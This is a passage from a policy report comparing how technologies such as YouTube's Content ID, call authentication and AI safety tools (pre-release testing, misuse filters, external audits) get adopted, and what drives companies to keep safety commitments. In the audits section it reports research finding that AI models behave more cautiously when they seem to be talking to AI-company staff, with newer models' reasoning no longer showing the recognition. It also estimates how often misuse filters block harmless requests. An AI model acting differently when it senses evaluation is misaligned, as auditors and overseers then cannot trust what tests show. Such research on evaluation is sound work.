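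Use of YouTube's Content ID has grown steadily. The figures below come from YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, RightsTech's *YouTube Copyright ID Claims Reach a New High* (2023), TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* and Van der Sar's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* (2026).

| Period | Content ID claims | Average per day |
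|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | 722 million | 4.0 million |
| Second half of 2022 | 826 million | 4.5 million |
| 2024 | 2.2 billion | 6.0 million |
| 2025 | 2.5 billion | 6.8 million |

Much of Content ID's appeal is financial. Before it existed, a studio that found its film on YouTube could have the clip removed but earned nothing from it. In 2024, rights holders chose to earn money from the video in over 90% of claims, according to Music In Africa's *YouTube pays $12b via Content ID, boosts music monetisation*. Total payments rose from $2 billion by July 2016 (Tubefilter, 2016) to $12 billion by the end of 2024. YouTube also keeps popular videos that it might otherwise have had to delete.

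YouTube has accepted many mistakes in return. Uploaders overturned more than 2.2 million copyright claims in the first half of 2021, as Sato reported in *YouTube reveals millions of incorrect copyright claims in six months* (2021). That is only about 0.3% of all claims, but roughly 12,000 a day, more than the classifier in the earlier example would have got wrong. A mistaken claim can also take a creator's income, which a mistaken label doesn't do directly. The true number of mistaken claims is unknown because few people dispute them, but Van der Sar reports that most disputes in 2025 succeeded.

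Content ID also leaves many creators without its protection. About 7,700 partners had access in 2024, and the number of eligible rights holders fell in 2025 while claims rose. An independent musician without access has to find copies of their music and report them.

YouTube's experience weakens the argument that a platform can't scan every upload or tolerate thousands of errors a day. YouTube did both when powerful companies wanted it to and everyone involved could make money. AI labels lack similar backing, because people fooled by a fake flood photo have no claim on its advertising revenue and can rarely sue. Deezer comes closest to facing such pressure, since it depends on the musicians whom AI-assisted fraud hurts.

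### Phone calls

Anyone with the right software can make a false number appear on the recipient's phone. STIR/SHAKEN, the American system for authenticating calls, works much like Content Credentials. The caller's phone company signs the call, and the recipient's company checks the signature. Signatures have three levels, none of which proves that the caller is honest. Level A means that the signing company knows its customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number. Level B means that it knows the customer but has not confirmed that right, and level C means that it knows only where the call entered its network.

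Phone companies had little reason to pay for signatures that mainly helped other companies' customers. In 2019, Congress passed the TRACED Act, which called for "the speedy implementation" of the signature system, as Trusty recalls in *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (2026). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave large phone companies until June 2021 to use it on the parts of their networks that run on internet technology.

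By 2023, 85% of calls between the seven largest carriers were signed, according to TNS (2024), which sells robocall protection to carriers. TNS (2025) reported 84% for the first half of 2025, so progress among these carriers had stopped. Across a wider range of calls, far fewer still have a signature when they arrive. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, from TransNexus, another vendor, shows that about 42% of calls arrived signed. That was up from about 36% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025*, but it was more than four years after the deadline.

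Older telephone equipment can't carry the signature, which is a large part of the problem. A call that starts and ends on modern networks may still lose its signature if it crosses an old one, just as a photo loses its manifest when a platform resizes it. In 2023, only 17% of calls from the largest carriers to smaller ones arrived signed. TransNexus suspects that some companies deliberately send calls through old equipment to hide that they had vouched for them. People similarly screenshot AI pictures to remove their credentials.

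The mandate seems to have worked where it applied, since signing is common between carriers that had to do it and rare where carriers were exempt because of old equipment. But the exempt networks would also have found signing hardest, so the mandate may not explain the whole difference.

It is also unclear whether more signatures reduced unwanted calls. TNS's *Mind the STIR/SHAKEN Gap* (2023) credits the system with cutting the seven largest carriers' share of unwanted robocalls from 8% to 2% in a year, but their share would also fall if robocallers moved to smaller carriers. TNS has since warned that an A-level signature is no longer a reliable sign of a legitimate call. In spring 2026, the FCC proposed tougher standards for these signatures and measures to close loopholes (*Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls*, 2026). The FCC's notice explains that the signatures still help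 trace calls to their source and help software flag probable spam.

Of the four technologies, this one most closely resembles content provenance, and its history is the least encouraging. California's rule against stripping provenance data will apply only where keeping the data is technically feasible, and the exemption for old phone equipment shows how much such an exception can leave out. The FCC also has an easier task than any regulator of AI content, because it has authority over every American phone company, whereas an AI picture can come from an open model on someone's home computer.

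### The five factors compared

These four technologies all survived, so they may make adoption look easier than it is. Felt and colleagues also tracked key pinning, which let a website tell browsers to accept only certain certificates. It protected visitors against forged certificates, but a site that lost its keys could lock out its visitors. In February 2017 only 0.5% of the top million sites used it.

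Each of the successful technologies had at least one disadvantage. Content ID was expensive and made many mistakes, but it brought in revenue. Matching child abuse images brought in none, but it was cheap and rarely wrong. Call authentication had the firmest legal backing and still has the widest gaps, because every network that carries a call has to pass on its signature. The ratings in the table are judgments based on these histories, with content provenance added for comparison.

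| Technology | Cost to the adopter | Error rate | Private benefit | Dependence on others | Legal or gatekeeper pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | High for small sites until 2015, then low | Low; a few visitors can't connect | Moderate: search ranking, browser features | Low once hosts and advertisers support it | Strong from browsers; an order for US federal sites |
| Matching known child abuse images | Low, with shared tools | Extremely low | Small, apart from avoiding scandal | Moderate: shared lists and formats | Duty to report but not to search in the US; strong public pressure |
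| Content ID | High | Low as a share of claims, but many in total | Large | Low: rights holders supply the recordings | Copyright suits and licence negotiations |
| Call authentication | Moderate; high for old networks | Unclear; top-level signatures have lost trust | Small for the company that signs | Very high: every network on the route | US mandate, with exemptions |
| Content provenance on platforms | Low to read and show, higher to keep | Very low for signed files, higher for classifiers | Small, sometimes negative | Low to read signed files, high to keep signals across platforms | Strong in China; weak elsewhere until California's duties begin |

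## What drives the adoption of AI safety tools in general?

Content provenance is one of many tools that AI companies have promised to use. Here, an AI safety tool means anything a company can use to find, limit or disclose the risks of its AI, such as a test for dangerous abilities, a filter that blocks harmful requests or an outside audit. Researchers have measured companies' adoption of several of these tools, mostly by reading what the companies publish about themselves, so the scores reflect how open a company is as well as how careful it is.

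### Do companies keep voluntary promises?

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies faced no penalty for breaking a commitment. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence of what they had done by the end of 2024.

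The study turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had kept the promise, so a zero could mean that it had broken the promise or had kept it without documenting it publicly.

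The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. They scored much lower on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good reason to keep their security measures secret, but Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each documented two of the three measures, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation.

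Provenance had the highest average score of the eight commitments, at 92%. Half the companies met it automatically because they made no audio or images, but the rest still averaged 84%. Google and Meta both scored 100%. Less than a year later, Indicator's first labelling audit found that both companies regularly failed to label content from their own generators on their own platforms.

These results are consistent with each other. The four provenance indicators covered marking audio, marking images, building a detection tool and working with the industry on standards, but none measured whether users saw a label. A company could do everything it had promised and still leave the person looking at the flood photo no better informed. Other safety promises have the same weakness, since a company can truthfully report that it tested a model even if the tests were easy or managers ignored the results.

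It is also unclear from the scores whether the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices were already closer to the commitments. They recommend that companies report what they have done to meet each commitment six months after making it, and that governments write commitments precise enough to check. Some of the 2023 wording was so vague that the researchers had to decide what counted as "empowering trust and safety teams".

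Companies did little better at keeping a more specific set of promises. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 20 companies agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks. Eight of them had not done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Publishing a framework is easier than keeping another promise the companies made in Seoul, which was not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits set in advance.

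### What do the indices show?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about building, testing and distributing their main AI model. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

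Part of the drop comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators stricter and added companies. The stricter criteria alone could explain why Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost between two and six points. Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is harder to explain that way, though Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* attaches the same caveat to the comparison. Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

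Companies that wrote their own reports for the index scored considerably higher than those whose information the researchers had to find, so a good score partly reflects a company's willingness to write a report.

The other index, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), relies on expert judgment. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven reviewers graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators collected up to 3 June. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The other five scored below 1.

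The reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked, and not every reviewer graded every area. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing about policy. The institute acknowledges it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. Small differences between grades therefore mean little, but the reviewers' comments on particular practices are useful.

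Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models approached certain dangers, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that voluntary commitments were eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

A pause is the safety measure that most clearly depends on rivals, because a company that pauses alone loses ground to those that continue. Most safety tools are easier to adopt alone. The answers below are rough judgments about three of these tools, based on the factors that helped explain the adoption of HTTPS and the other earlier technologies.

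| Question | Testing before release | Misuse filters | External audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The developer, above all if a result delays the launch | The developer, and users whose harmless requests it blocks | Usually the developer |
| Who benefits? | The developer and the public | The developer and possible victims | Customers, regulators and the public |
| What does an error cost? | A missed danger or a needless delay | A harmful answer or an annoyed customer | False confidence or an unfair finding |
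| Must rivals cooperate? | Not to run a test, but it helps when acting on one | No | No, though common standards help |
| Who can check? | Outsiders, once they have access to the model | Anyone with an account, in part | Few people, unless the full report is public |

### Testing before release

The big developers test their models. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind their highest marks for risk assessment, a C+ each, and praised OpenAI for covering a broad range of risks. Developers have their own reasons to test, since they need to know what they are selling and want to find embarrassing failures before their customers do.

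Outsiders learn less from the results than they might expect from the number of tests. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat their evaluations. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model that has already seen the questions will get a misleadingly high score. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the models the institute reviewed. In such a trial, some volunteers use the AI and others use only ordinary tools, and researchers compare how well the two groups do at tasks related to causing harm.

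Independent review is even rarer. Reviewers noted that Google DeepMind had no formal audit of its safety evaluations, and that it and OpenAI paid some of their outside testers. Even an honest tester has a reason to soften criticism if they hope for another contract. Timing can also limit what a test achieves. OpenAI disclosed that its external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, so staff could have caused or suffered harm before the testing was complete.

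Acting on a test result often costs more than the test itself. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day and a test costs $2 million. If the test finds a problem that takes ten days to fix, the delay costs $100 million, 50 times as much as the test. The loss will be smaller if customers wait and larger if they sign with a competitor. A company can therefore run tests on its own and still hesitate to act on the results unless its rivals do the same. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, OpenAI's safety framework leaves room to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do.

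This resembles a platform that reads Content Credentials without showing users a label. In both cases the company has paid for the information and might lose business by using it. But a developer usually gains more from a test than a platform gains from reading a manifest, because the test can also reveal faults that would put customers off.

### Misuse filters

A misuse filter checks an AI model's inputs or outputs and blocks help with things like weapons or hacking. It benefits the developer much more directly than a provenance label benefits a platform, because it can make a model safe enough to sell. Wan and colleagues report that several companies said they needed safeguards to reduce biological risks enough to release their models.

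Filters make many mistakes when dangerous requests are rare, just as classifiers do when AI posts are rare. Suppose people send a chatbot a billion requests a day and one in a million is dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous requests and blocks 0.1% of the others will stop 950 dangerous requests and about a million harmless ones, so only about one blocked request in a thousand is dangerous.

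No platform could accept AI labels that were wrong 99.9% of the time. A chatbot developer might accept a filter that blocks only one harmless request in a thousand, because the user can rephrase the question and, unlike with a wrong AI label, nobody else sees the mistake. The developer would still lose some goodwill over blocked requests, and biologists or security researchers would run into the filter far more often than most people.

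Failing to block a harmful request can cost a developer much more than failing to label AI content costs a platform. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death suits against companies including OpenAI and Google over chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm. In one, the family of Adam Raine alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. Courts have yet to decide many of the questions these suits raise, but the suits give managers a reason to pay for safeguards but not for labels. xAI received an F for current harms after reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs.

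A filter also works without cooperation from competitors. If Anthropic blocks a request for help with a pathogen, Claude won't provide that help, whatever Google or Meta does. A watermark on OpenAI's images is useful only if somebody else reads it. This is the clearest difference between filters and provenance tools, and it makes slow adoption by rivals a weak reason for having no filter.

One company's filter can't stop someone from asking a different model. People who download an open model may also be able to remove its safeguards by training it further, which is why the Future of Life Institute grades companies on whether they protect against that. So companies adopt filters readily when they run their own service and want to protect it, and least readily when they give up control of the model.

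Checking whether a filter works is relatively easy. Anyone with an account can send a chatbot forbidden requests, much as Indicator posted AI pictures to see which got labels. Public benchmarks do this on a larger scale. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute cautioned, though, that good benchmark scores amount to "basic functionality" and that companies with strong scores had also faced serious allegations of harm. Benchmarks use prepared questions, so they may miss problems that arise when a troubled teenager talks to a chatbot for months.

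### External audits

An audit could reveal what outsiders can't test, such as whether managers overruled a safety team. In September 2026, several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside audits. The agreement had no deadlines at first, but on 3 December the White House announced dates for six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

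By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor just by signing a contract.

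The auditor's task is also loosely defined. The companies agreed that the internal team and the auditor would "monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord leaves open who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls, later tests those controls within a narrow scope, and reports that they work. Customers could easily mistake the result for approval of the whole system.

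Desai's company sells AI audits, so it could gain business from stricter rules about who may do them. But the objection is sound, because hiring an auditor could mean as little as having a seat on C2PA's steering committee did for Google and Meta in 2025.

Auditors describe further obstacles in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none. Auditors mainly need to talk to people. They also need expertise to match each role in the development team, which few people have.

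In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, with as much access as the company's own risk staff and the right to publish. That would solve the problem of access, but the evaluators might become loyal to the people they work beside. Chiodo imagines auditors who go to Friday drinks with the staff and then have to criticise their friends. Amodei would also let Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary details from a report, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expects arguments over those redactions to be political and commercial. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

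Even an auditor with full access can't be sure of seeing a model's normal behaviour. In August, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found that leading models behaved differently depending on who they appeared to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work for an AI company. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning did not. Unlike an accountant checking invoices, an AI auditor may therefore have to disguise the test.

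Some of these problems have practical remedies. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties and state what they left out. She also describes a new service, from an accountants' association and an AI certification company, that repeats its technical tests of AI agents every quarter. The repetition matters because developers update their products so often. A common standard would help customers compare reports. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Such a body could also stop developers from seeking out a lenient tester, as long as the companies funding it didn't control its findings.

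American states have started to address what the accord leaves out. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes laws passed in 2026. California will create a register of AI auditors, ban unregistered ones, and set up working groups on audit standards. Virginia is studying a licensing system. Illinois has gone furthest and will require yearly independent audits of companies that develop the most advanced models.

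The Illinois requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of revenue, and for the largest developers it is trivial. Publicity may influence companies more than the fines do, since the law also requires them to publish information about their audits.

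### Why do companies use one tool and not another?

The scoring studies assess companies from the outside, so they can show that a tool is missing but rarely why. The Future of Life Institute sent companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. The questions covered policies, tests and outside evaluators' financial ties to the company. However, companies can choose what to disclose, and the institute did not survey the engineers and managers who decide whether to delay a launch.

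Chiodo's complaint about documents, which draws on his own experience, suggests that a company can formally cooperate with an audit while giving the auditor little chance to learn how it makes decisions. Anonymous interviews with product managers about safety tools they had rejected would be a better guide than another scorecard. They could show which tools failed in testing and which worked but delayed a launch.

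Staff can also put pressure on a company, but they need protection to do it. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence. A good policy may not be enough, because reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with one. They criticised Meta in particular for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

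### Could reputation, customers and staff be enough?

Some people think that companies will adopt good safety tools without being forced to. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the US vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them when the accord was announced. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary rules let companies try different approaches and use the same one in several countries. A detailed law written today could also lock in a poor auditing method, because there is no settled way to audit an advanced model.

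Business customers seem to reward openness, since the three highest scorers in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. A bank that builds on a model answers to its own regulators and customers, so it can demand details that an ordinary chatbot user would be unlikely to ask for. Public scores can also lead companies to disclose more. When the index's researchers asked companies for reports in 2024, the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, though no law required it. Companies sometimes also give up revenue to keep limits on how their models are used. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, according to the Future of Life Institute.

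But these forces seem to work unevenly. IBM may be open partly because it has fewer secrets to protect from the leading developers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the transparency index, and Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, a company near the middle can safely drop a disclosure if its competitors do the same. The gains of 2024 didn't last, even allowing for the stricter criteria.

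Reputation also depends on what outsiders can see. Customers notice when a chatbot refuses a harmless question, and journalists notice when it answers a harmful one. Neither can see whether a company skipped an internal test, just as viewers can't see that Instagram has read a manifest without displaying the result. This is probably why companies have adopted filters more readily than independent audits, although no study has compared the two directly. In both auditing and provenance, the people who would benefit most, such as the public or viewers on other platforms, don't pay for the work.

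Purely voluntary cases are also hard to find. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the accord's signatories know the White House is considering whether to make it binding. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated their safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Once companies have decided to do safety work, they may also prefer a law requiring it, because the law binds their competitors too. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audit requirement.

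Wang and colleagues caution that voluntary and mandatory AI rules are both too new to provide much evidence on which works better. The Illinois law will offer one of the first comparisons. From 2028, researchers could see whether developers just above the $500 million threshold get more thorough audits than those just below it. They could also see whether the companies that hired auditors under the accord had already learned anything from those auditors.
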